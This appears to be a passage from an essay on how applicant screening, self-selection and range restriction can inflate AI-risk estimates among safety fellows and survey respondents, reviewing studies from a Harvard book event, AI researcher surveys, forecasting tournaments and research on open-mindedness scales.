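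The formula holds for any method of choosing people, including an argument among assessors, because it only rearranges the averages. But you can't know *ρ* until you have both the decisions and the applicants' estimates. Researchers studying surveys of Covid vaccination had the equivalent information because official records gave them the true uptake. The formula also shows why small correlations matter when places are scarce. If 5% of applicants are admitted, a *ρ* of 0.05 moves the centre of the risk estimates from 5% to nearly 7%.

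### Screens that turn away only a few

Some screens don't rank anybody. A programme might reject applicants who seem to dismiss the whole subject, and then choose among the rest by criteria that have nothing to do with their views. A simpler formula covers the rejection step:

shift = share excluded × (average of those who pass − average of those excluded)

Survey statisticians use the same formula for people who don't answer. *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics* (Bose, 2001) gives it as the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The formula also fits American death-penalty trials, where courts remove some potential jurors because of their views on execution.

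Suppose the screen excludes 15% of applicants, whose average risk estimate is 5%, and the other 85% average 20%. The average for all applicants is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 5, or 17.75%, so the screen raises the average by 2.25 percentage points. Multiplying the excluded share by the difference between the two groups' averages gives the same result, since 15% of 15 points is 2.25 points. This formula also works in log-odds, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

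Excluding a few people therefore can't move the average far unless their estimates are very different from everyone else's. Even if the excluded 15% all thought catastrophe was impossible, the shift in this example would be only 3 points. The ranking formula also gives a small shift. Groen Kennisnet's rule for shares above one half gives an *i* of about 0.27 when 85% pass, less than a sixth of its value for the top 10%.

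A screen that shifts the centre of risk estimates only slightly can still greatly reduce the variety of views. In the earlier example, where applicants' estimates centred on 5%, turning away everyone who puts the risk below 1% would exclude about 14% of applicants and move the centre only to about 7%. It would also remove every applicant who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

You can't infer much about the shift from the rejection rate alone. The US National Research Council's review *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and the bias in its results. It also describes a comparison between a survey with a 25% response rate and a more rigorous version with a 50% rate, in which 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable. Similarly, rejecting 15% of a programme's applicants for their attitude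 might shift risk estimates even if rejecting 95% on a coding test would not.

### One screen after another

Most programmes have several steps, and the shifts add up in log-odds. Suppose a programme first keeps the top 20% of applicants by essay score, and *r* is 0.3. This moves the centre by 0.63, from 5% to 9%. The programme then interviews those people and admits half of them, which makes *i* about 0.80. If *r* is again 0.3 among the people interviewed, the interview adds about 0.35 and the centre rises to 12%.

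The programme has admitted 10% of its applicants, as in the first example, but the centre is now at 12% instead of 10% because the essay and the interview each reflect something about risk estimates that the other misses. If the interviewers had repeated the essay marks, the result would have been the same as admitting the top tenth on the essay, and the interview would have added only about 0.16. The values for the second step have to come from the people who reached it, whose estimates vary a little less than those of all applicants (a standard deviation of 1.45 instead of 1.5 here).

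A later step can also partly undo an earlier one. If the interviewers favoured well-argued doubt, making *r* −0.3 at their step, the centre would fall back from 9% to between 6% and 7%.

People's decisions about whether to apply act as an earlier, unplanned screen. For example, the people qualified for a fellowship might be centred on 2%, again with a standard deviation of 1.5. If 5% of them apply, and the correlation between eagerness to apply and risk estimate is 0.3, the formula gives a shift of 0.3 × 2.063 × 1.5, or 0.93, which puts the applicants at about 5%. The programme's own screen then takes them to about 10%. The organisers can see the move from 5% to 10%, but more than half of the total shift in log-odds happened before their screen began.

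Surveys of volunteering have a similar problem. The National Research Council describes research finding that people who do volunteer work are more willing to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates contain too many volunteers. The usual statistical adjustments can't remove this difference because it appears within demographic groups. For the same reason, balancing a cohort by gender, nationality or degree subject won't correct for prior inclination if the more worried people in every group are the ones who apply.

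Screening continues after admission, because some fellows leave early and others never take a job in the field. Someone who answers a survey of AI safety researchers has typically read about the subject, applied to a programme, been admitted, found work and agreed to answer. If each of these five steps raised the odds by half, a shift that would look modest on its own, together they would raise a group's central risk estimate from 2% to about 13%.

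### Why the sceptics who get in tend to be unusually open

Screens also change how qualities correlate among the people who pass. In the general population, people who are good at the long jump are probably good at the 110 metres too. But according to *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (Weissman, 2019), the two are strongly negatively correlated among Olympic decathletes. A decathlete who is relatively weak in one event must be strong in others, or they wouldn't have reached the Olympics.

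Suppose that openness and prior inclination are unrelated among a programme's applicants, and that both raise the score equally. Nothing else counts, and the top 10% get in. If we measure both qualities in standard deviations from the average, an applicant's two figures have to add up to at least 1.8. This is what it means for three kinds of applicant:

| Prior inclination | Openness needed | Chance of admission | Average openness of those admitted |
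|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below average | 2.8 above average | 1 in 400 | 3.1 above average |
| Average | 1.8 above average | 1 in 29 | 2.2 above average |
| 1 above average | 0.8 above average | 1 in 5 | 1.4 above average |

Sceptics and believers were equally open when they applied, but the few sceptics admitted are much more open than the believers admitted. Among everyone admitted, the correlation between openness and prior inclination is about −0.7. The screen restricts the sum of openness and inclination to a narrow range but leaves the difference between them as varied as before. When the sum hardly varies, more of one quality means less of the other. For a milder screen that admits the top half, Weissman gives the exact correlation as −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47.

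Statisticians call admission a *collider* because it has two separate causes. Richard McElreath's *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* applies the idea to research. If reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, the most newsworthy studies they accept will tend to be less trustworthy, even if the two qualities are unrelated among submissions. Solomon Kurz's online version simulates 200 grant proposals with two unrelated qualities and funds the top 10%. Among the funded proposals, the correlation between the two qualities is −0.77, close to the theoretical figure for such a small sample.

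Openness and prior inclination may well be positively correlated among real applicants, particularly if "open" means finding the argument worth one's time. A positive correlation would weaken the effect but not necessarily remove it. In McElreath's code (2017), two qualities start with a correlation of 0.25, and selecting the top 10% should turn that into about −0.56. The correlation among applicants would have to be above 0.7 to stay positive after a screen this strict.

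The figure of −0.7 is still an extreme case, because real scores include other things. If ability and references counted as much as openness and prior inclination, and all four were unrelated, the correlation would be only about −0.26. The two-quality screen would also produce a very large shift, moving the centre of risk estimates from 5% to about 25% if they followed prior inclination exactly.

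### How this misleads people who check the screen

A screen that rewards a prior inclination to believe in AI risk would admit sceptics only if they made up for their doubts with something else, such as greater openness. The sceptics it admitted would then tend to be more open than the believers. So if an organiser tests the fellows' openness, compares the results with their risk estimates and finds that the sceptics are more open, this doesn't show that the programme was fair to them, let alone generous.

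She might instead calculate *r* from the fellows' application scores and put it into the ranking formula. But a correlation weakens when you examine only people who already passed a screen, an effect called *range restriction*. If *r* is 0.5 among all applicants and the top 10% get in, it will be only about 0.23 among the fellows. She would then calculate that the centre had moved from 5% to 9%, when it had moved to 16%.

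Range restriction also makes it hard to tell whether a criterion is useful. Weissman cites a Swedish driving test in which the correlation between two parts fell by more than half when researchers looked only at people who had passed the first part. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) simulated graduate admissions in which two qualities contributed to students' performance. Correlations among the admitted students depended as much on how the committee chose them as on what caused good performance. If the committee weighted the criteria badly, a useful quality could look harmful. So if fellows with high openness marks do no better than the others, openness might still have been worth selecting for.

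The same distortion can sometimes expose a bias. In *A Way to Detect Bias*, the startup investor Paul Graham (2015) points out that if a screen is harder on one type of applicant, those who get through have to be better, so they should outperform the others selected. His example is a venture capital firm that found startups with female founders had outperformed its other investments by 63%, though the firm excluded Uber, its most successful investment, from the comparison. By this reasoning, if a programme's sceptical fellows did noticeably better research than its believers, the programme would have reason to think it had held sceptics to a higher standard.

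Graham's test requires the groups of applicants to have roughly equal ability and the performance measure to be free of the bias being tested for. The second condition is hard to meet in a fellowship. If mentors think that a fellow who puts the risk at 1% has poor judgement, their ratings will hide the advantage the test is meant to detect. Counting a fellow's working experiments or checking their proofs for errors would be safer.

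### Discussion inside the group

Fellows can also draw the wrong lessons from one another. Believers meet sceptics who listen carefully and admit weak points, and may conclude that doubters don't hold their position very firmly. The believers whom sceptics meet are less willing to listen, so sceptics may conclude that worrying about AI makes people dogmatic. These patterns are real within the cohort but may not exist among the applicants or in the wider world.

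The screen can also affect who changes their mind. Suppose a fellow at 1% and a fellow at 30% discuss the risk for a month, and the arguments on each side are equally good. The sceptic is more open, so she moves 30% of the way towards the believer in log-odds, while the believer moves 10% of the way towards her. They finish at about 3% and 23%, and their log-odds midpoint rises from the equivalent of 6% to nearly 9%. This happens only if openness means willingness to be persuaded, since someone can listen patiently without changing their mind. When it does happen, the organisers will see a sceptic honestly change her mind after a good discussion, but the midpoint will have risen partly because of who they let in.

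## Telling selection from persuasion

If the organisers asked every fellow for a risk estimate on the first and last days, they would at least know how much of the final average the fellows arrived with. Most surveys collect only one estimate from each person, so they can't show how much of the gap in estimates between people who know the case for AI catastrophe well and everyone else existed before the first group learned it.

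With two surveys and an average for the wider population, the gap splits into two parts:

final gap = (average on arrival − average in the wider population) + (average afterwards − average on arrival)

Suppose a company's engineers put the risk from AI at 5% on average, and those who sign up for a reading group on AI risk average 15% when they start and 20% when they finish. Of the final 15-point gap between the group and the company average, 10 points were there at the start and 5 appeared after they joined.

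You can't safely attribute all of the 10 points to selection or all of the 5 points to persuasion. A worrying news story could have raised everybody's estimate during the same weeks, including the estimates of engineers who never came. Members who found the readings silly might also stop attending, so the before and after estimates need to come from the same people. The people who sign up may also be easier to persuade than their colleagues, in which case the 5 points are a poor guide to how the readings would affect anyone else. Some members may have read a good deal before they joined, so part of the 10 points could be earlier persuasion.

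A cleaner study would start with people who hadn't chosen to engage, which is also what is needed to test Trammell's model. Researchers would draw engineers at random, ask for their estimates, give a random half of them a serious course of reading that includes the best replies from critics, and then ask everyone for their estimates again. News would reach both halves, so the difference in how much their estimates changed would be the effect of the reading. The researchers should count everyone assigned the reading, including those who don't finish it. They could also ask everyone at the start whether they would have read the material unprompted. The difference in starting estimates between those who say yes and those who say no would measure selection directly.

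About 160 people in each half of the study would usually be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 6.6%, if estimates vary as much as in the earlier examples (a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds) and most people's answers are fairly stable (a correlation of 0.8 between the two surveys). Existing studies each have part of this design.

### A book event at Harvard

The clearest before-and-after figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came. Before and after the event, they could fill in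 an anonymous survey that asked them to choose one of seven probability bands for AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

The 89 people who completed both surveys averaged 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The gap between the two groups was therefore 40.7 points after the event, but 34.3 of those points, about five sixths, existed before it.

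That fraction is only rough. The Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the answers. The researchers typed in a number instead of choosing a range, and answered more than two years earlier, when AI was much less capable. They are also an odd stand-in for the wider population, since most of the 89 worked outside academia or had retired. The ideal comparison would be with people who saw the event advertised but did not attend.

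The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This question avoids the problem of wording because it used the exact words of a 2023 public statement that other pollsters had also used. Before the event, 93% of respondents agreed, and afterwards 96% did. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed in a July 2023 poll, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. Most of the gap between respondents and either group therefore existed before the event. The question does understate persuasion, because 93% leaves little room for a rise. The share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

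The talk persuaded some people, or at least they changed their answers. Of the 35 people who moved to a different band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. There was no comparison group, but outside news is unlikely to explain a change within an hour. A likelier problem is that people may feel some pressure to agree with an author they have just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If many of them left unimpressed, the average rise among the 89 who filled in both overstates the talk's effect.

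Newcomers moved most. This is how the changes varied with how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments (leaving out one person who had heard nothing):

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
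| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row rests on two people changing their answers, which is too few to show that expertise makes people resistant or that the counterarguments worked on experts. But the general pattern makes sense, because someone who has read a lot about AI risk has already heard most of what a short talk contains. If most fellows did their reading before they applied, a survey on the first day of the fellowship may come too late to detect much of the persuasion.

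### What familiarity on arrival can show

Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between the Harvard audience's familiarity with the topic and their estimates on arrival. If earlier reading had produced the high starting estimates, people who had read a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The newcomers were already about as worried as everyone else, which suggests that the high average was due more to who attended than to what they had studied.

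This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that familiarity and risk estimates are unrelated among people in general. Everyone in the sample had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Someone who knows little about AI risk might come only if the title matches a worry they already have, while someone who has followed the debate for years might come out of interest, however large they think the risk is. This selection could hide a positive correlation in the wider population, just as selection creates a negative one among Olympic decathletes.

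For the same reason, it doesn't refute the idea that people who find the arguments plausible are more likely to study them.

With 89 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 wouldn't have reached statistical significance. People also rated their own familiarity, and did so after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed their idea of what counts as "a great deal".

After the event, familiarity and risk estimates *were* correlated, at −0.25, because the newcomers' estimates had risen above the experts'. Someone who surveyed the audience only afterward would have found that people who knew more tended to be less worried, and might have concluded that study reduces concern. The first survey shows that this pattern had emerged only in the previous hour.

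### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 16.2% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues that was the largest of its kind at the time. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. A random subset of 1,321 got the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave very high estimates.

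The survey by Grace's team had a response rate of 15%, so selection could have strongly affected its results, as it may have affected Müller and Bostrom's poll. The team tried to prevent this by describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and by offering everyone $50 or an equivalent reward, which gave people with no interest in catastrophe a reason to take part. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

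AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the organisation's own survey method, adds a better check. The survey asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to join a survey to promote their view of it, so committed believers can't explain the 5%.

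This seems to me about as convincing as a check on a one-off survey can be.

But it covers only the median, and the 16.2% average is more sensitive to a few very worried respondents. It also covers only who answered the survey, while selection may have begun with who became an AI researcher. People who expect AI to end in disaster might avoid building it, which would make the whole profession less worried than equally well-informed outsiders.

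In the survey, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But on a related question, about the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task, both groups had a median of 5%. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell how to interpret such differences between the groups. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it because it worries them.

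Even if persuasion explained the whole difference, a lot of thought would typically take an AI researcher only from 5% to 9%, far below the 50% that the Harvard audience arrived with. A fellowship could shift people's views more than this, because "a lot" meant only having thought enough to hold a view, and a fellowship involves far more than that.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still said the results were coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), a November paper that put the same question to 241 AI models, still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

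### Does unfamiliarity cause low concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their familiarity with several ideas from AI safety and their agreement with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's risk estimate.) Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and just 21% knew it well or fairly well.

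The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", and at −0.30 with the view that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

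In Field's interpretation, experts dismiss the risk partly because they haven't encountered the arguments, so explaining the basic ideas better should help. In the selection interpretation, experts never studied the ideas because they had little concern about the risk. Both interpretations predict the same negative correlations, and both could be partly true.

A small group may also account for much of the pattern. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the ERA fellowship, where he did the study. They disagreed more strongly than the others that the risks are overstated, by about 1.4 standard deviations. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, a modest guess for people who work in the field, the correlation across the sample would be about −0.18 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone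 else. Most of them had already passed the fellowship's selection process, so that selection could explain part of the apparent effect of knowledge.

In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks," and agreement had almost no correlation with familiarity with the ideas. This result fits neither selection nor persuasion very well. Many experts who don't know the ideas evidently don't despise the subject, and may just be too busy to learn about it.

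Field's survey also included an experiment that bears on which of the two readings is right. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four short passages. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. Another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a third was an older warning about technology in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, the control, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the statements before and after reading. If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, the passages about risk should have raised concern more than the magazine article did.

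They had no statistically significant effect. Concern rose slightly on average, but people reacted much the same way to all four passages. This counts against the simplest version of Field's reading, in which experts would worry more if somebody told them the argument.

The experiment is weak evidence because only 87 people got past the reading stage, about 22 per passage, and a sample that small could easily miss a change of half a point on a five-point scale. The reading took less than five minutes, which is too short to learn a field. The 24 people who dropped out could also have biased the result, if those who found the subject tiresome were the most likely to leave.

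### Showing the arguments to people who weren't looking for them

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans read arguments that AI is risky and rated how compelling they were. Every argument, including the control, averaged between 2 and 3 on the scale. The arguments that most raised estimates of the risk were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as technology moving too fast. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although people often use it to justify concern about AI in public.

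The changes were small. PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary of the study, reports that estimates rose by an average of 1.3% among about 570 people when they saw no counterarguments. When they also saw counterarguments, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. The answers also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, and that effect could easily be larger than a change of one or two points.

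Newcomers at Harvard moved by 12 points. One explanation is that people who choose to attend a talk are easier to persuade than people who happen to be taking a survey. Another is that an hour with an author is more persuasive than a few paragraphs on a screen. The two studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. A fairly inexpensive way to find out would be to show a recording of the Harvard event to a random sample of the public.

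That study would need a control group. *Paper Summary* describes an experiment on whether news articles and videos make Americans and Dutch people more aware of extinction risk from AI. Every participant got the same treatment between two surveys. Without a group that saw something else, it's hard to separate the effect of the videos from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

### Eight weeks of argument

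In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority. For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for future events that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

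The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds.

Even that small change wasn't all due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. An observer who hadn't asked for reasons would have credited the sceptics with persuading those three.

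Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and after 80 hours of work these sceptics had heard what Trammell calls the later rounds of argument. Believers can hardly reply, then, that the sceptics hadn't engaged properly.

One participant objected, in the comments on the institute's post, that the institute chose the sceptics because they were sceptical. Failing to convince a random group of good forecasters would be a bad sign for an argument, but failing to convince people picked for disagreeing with it is much weaker evidence. The objection is right, and it applies to the other group too. Since the institute picked both groups for their opinions, the gap between them at the start isn't evidence of the effect of studying AI risk. Only the changes in their opinions are, and these people were probably harder to move than most.

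An expert from the sceptical group replied that the changes were still informative. The sceptics could have started with low estimates, found flaws in their early thinking, and gone up by a few percentage points. They had 80 hours to do so, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. This reply seems fair. The result shows that able people can study the case at length without coming to accept it, though it doesn't show how a typical applicant to a fellowship would react.

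### The earlier tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, avoids part of the objection. Its superforecasters qualified through their records on other questions, not their opinions of AI, though they chose to enter a tournament about existential risk. It rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. According to figures cited by Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk.

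A superforecaster who took part argued, in the same comments, that the two projects provide stronger evidence together. In the tournament, a fairly ordinary group of superforecasters heard the arguments under poor conditions and didn't change their views much. In the later project, a more sceptical group heard them under much better conditions and didn't change their views much either. So the less sceptical superforecasters probably wouldn't have changed theirs much under good conditions. This is plausible, but nobody tested the most important combination, which would have given an ordinary group of superforecasters 80 hours with the best advocates.

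Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared participants' forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. On 38 questions about several kinds of risk, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall, so neither group's record is a good reason to ignore its estimate for 2100.

### Prior inclination as a way of reasoning

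The long debate also gives some idea of where prior inclination comes from. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity seemed very unlikely from the start. The concerned participants started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted such arguments were much use for predicting the future and wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

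One commenter wondered whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or makes an exception for this one. If the group trusts them in general, an openness screen could select for that trust by accident. A programme that rewards applicants for patiently following a long theoretical argument, without asking whether they accept it, would favour people who reason like the concerned group. Applicants who think long arguments about the future usually go wrong would get lower marks for openness, even if they could follow every step.

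The two groups also disagreed less than the headline figures suggest. When the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in human well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. A programme that asked only for a probability of extinction by 2100 would place these two groups at opposite ends of the scale, even though it would have trouble telling them apart by their answers about the next thousand years.

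### Expert panels since 2025

Newer studies have better estimates but still don't measure exposure to the arguments. The best source is the panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. The May and June 2026 round, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), included a question about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly.

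Some of the difference between a worried person and a relaxed one may therefore come from what they expect AI to be able to do, rather than from how they judge the rest of the case for catastrophe. Two applicants could agree about every conditional probability and still give estimates of 3% and 9%, because only one of them expects rapid progress.

In the same round, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, slightly above the experts' 62% and twice the public's 35%. This suggests that superforecasters aren't simply unworried about AI. But an event of that size is a far smaller disaster than extinction, so the result doesn't show that the sceptics of 2023 have changed their minds.

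The published results compare experts with superforecasters and the public, and slow progress with rapid progress, but they don't compare people who have studied the case for catastrophe with people who haven't. A panel is well suited to this comparison because it surveys the same people repeatedly. If each round asked what they had read about AI risk since the last one, researchers could see whether their estimates rose after they started reading or were already higher beforehand.

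Paying people to review the arguments can also reach those who wouldn't have read them unprompted. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for superforecasters to review a long report by its analyst Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power are an existential risk. Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the reviewers gave probabilities for the report's separate premises as well as for catastrophe. Probabilities for each premise show which step a doubter rejects. To measure persuasion as well, the organisers would need the same probabilities from each reviewer before they read the report, and from some superforecasters who never read it.

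## Two measured cases: open-mindedness scales and death-penalty juries

None of these studies tested an openness screen, but researchers in two other fields have studied similar tests. Psychologists found that a questionnaire about open-mindedness gave religious people lower scores than it should have. Psychologists and lawyers spent decades studying what happens when American courts remove jurors who won't consider a death sentence. In both cases, a test of what people were willing to consider correlated with what they concluded.

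### A questionnaire that was harder for religious people

*Actively open-minded thinking* is the habit of looking for evidence against your own view, considering alternatives and taking your time before settling on an answer. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. High scorers do better on many tests of reasoning and are less likely to be superstitious, so a fellowship might reasonably consider using the scale.

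*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) describes 25 years of work on one version of the open-mindedness scale. In 1999 Stanovich's group added nine statements about changing one's mind. Such statements include "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence" and "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs". Agreeing with the second lowers your score.

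Other researchers later made short versions of seven or eight statements, at least half of which were about revising beliefs. In one study, scores on a short version correlated between −0.58 and −0.70 with various measures of religiosity. Two more studies found −0.61 and −0.67. Correlations that strong are rare in psychology, and taken at face value they imply that being religious is nearly the same thing as being closed-minded. Stanovich's own scales were longer, and only 24% to 30% of their statements were about revising beliefs. Their correlations with religiosity had consistently been between −0.25 and −0.40.

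The statements don't specify a belief, so each reader has to supply one. Stanovich and Toplak suspected that a religious person thinks of their faith, while a secular person thinks of something like preferring Pepsi to Coke. The two might be equally willing to change their minds about soft drinks and equally unwilling to give up their deepest convictions, but the secular person would score higher. For comparison, they suggest asking a secular person who agreed with one of the statements whether new information would make them regret voting against Donald Trump.

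Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, tested the wording on 539 Americans. They randomly gave about half the participants statements about "beliefs" and the rest nearly identical statements about "opinions". Scores correlated with religious belief at −0.42 in the first group and −0.20 in the second, a gap that would arise by chance about once in a hundred tries. In the "beliefs" group, 43% scored at or below the middle of the scale, which the researchers counted as resisting evidence, compared with 20% in the "opinions" group.

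Pennycook and colleagues point out that people may be more willing to change an opinion, which can be a matter of taste, than a belief about what is true. That could explain why scores rose, but it less easily explains why the link with religion halved, unless the word "belief" affects religious people more than others. An earlier experiment by Stanovich and Toplak found that it does. Stanovich and Toplak now put the real correlation at about −0.20 to −0.30, and the 13-statement scale they recommend doesn't use the word.

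Suppose a fellowship's openness score correlated with applicants' risk estimates as strongly as these two versions did with religious belief, but positively. If the programme admitted the top 10% by that score, and estimates varied as in the earlier examples, a correlation of 0.42 would move the centre of the risk estimates from 5% to about 14%, and a correlation of 0.20 would move it to about 8%.

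### Why nobody noticed

The biased statements stayed in the scale for about twenty years. Stanovich and Toplak write that the problem never occurred to them, "perhaps because of our own secular biases". Everyone who wrote the statements was secular, and they admit they would have spotted the problem sooner if religious people had scored as more open-minded.

This remark applies directly to AI risk. People who run AI safety programmes mostly think the risk is serious. If applicants with high openness marks were more worried than the rest, the organisers would take this as a sign that the marks were working, since open-minded people ought to find a good argument convincing. They would probably investigate much sooner if the open-minded applicants were less worried.

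Some older questionnaires were more crudely one-sided. A widely used personality test includes a statement that we should look to religious authorities for moral decisions, and counts agreement as closed-minded. The test has no matching statement about secular authorities such as bioethicists. In Quillette's *The Social Science Monoculture Doubles Down* (2021), Stanovich describes how other researchers rewrote a test of authoritarianism, swapping statements that conservatives tend to agree with for matching ones aimed at liberals. Liberals then scored as more authoritarian. An AI programme would make the same mistake if it gave credit for questioning the majority of AI researchers but not for questioning well-known safety researchers.

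### Whether a question means the same to both sides

A more general test is whether a question means the same thing to a sceptic and a believer who are equally open. Both may think of AI catastrophe when they read the statement "I am willing to take strange ideas about the future seriously". The applicant who puts the risk at 30% already takes AI catastrophe seriously, so she can agree without conceding anything. To the applicant who puts it at 1%, agreeing sounds like a concession. If they answer differently, the difference could come entirely from what they already believe.

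Other questions would be harder for someone who believes AI is dangerous. "I would change my career plans if the evidence turned against them" is easy to agree with if your plans don't depend on AI being dangerous. So a form can be unfair in either direction, and reading it may not reveal which, because the reader also supplies their own examples.

A programme could check for this problem by comparing sceptics and believers who match on measures outside the questionnaire. Suppose it finds 100 sceptics and 100 believers who were equally good at summarising an unfamiliar argument and equally willing to revise a forecast on an unrelated subject. If 80 of the believers agree with a statement about openness and only 50 of the sceptics do, the statement is probably measuring something besides openness. Matching people on the rest of the questionnaire would be less convincing, because the other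 statements might have the same flaw.

But a correlation that survives better wording isn't necessarily a bias. Stanovich and Toplak's *Trust and Contested Beliefs* reports that liberals score higher than conservatives even on the revised scale (a correlation of 0.36). To test whether the scale was just measuring liberalism, Stanovich and Toplak looked at attitudes and claims that appeal to liberals but that an open-minded person should reject. One was the claim that Trump's campaign staged the attempt to assassinate him in July 2024. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to believe it (0.34), but people with higher open-mindedness scores were less likely to (−0.15). The pattern was similar for left-wing authoritarianism. So the scale overlaps with liberal politics but also measures something else.

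I think this is the most useful idea in this research for AI programmes. An organiser could give applicants a bad argument for catastrophe, such as one that misreads an experiment, and a bad argument for safety. If applicants with high openness marks are no better than others at rejecting the bad argument for catastrophe, the marks may only be measuring sympathy with the conclusion. If they reject both arguments, a moderate correlation between the marks and risk estimates is less worrying.

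### What general open-mindedness doesn't predict

*Myside bias* is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what you already believe and want to be true. Stanovich and Toplak report that, in study after study, scores on the open-mindedness scale don't predict it. This is surprising, because avoiding myside bias is close to the definition of open-mindedness. People with high scores do better on many other reasoning tasks, but they seem about as one-sided as anyone else about their own convictions.

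How one-sided someone is also varies by subject. A person may be very fair about economics and very unfair about religion. In the *Quillette* essay, Stanovich concludes that the tendency to revise beliefs depends on the belief and is not a general trait. The only good way to find out how someone treats evidence on a disputed subject is to show them evidence against a belief they hold about it and see what they do.

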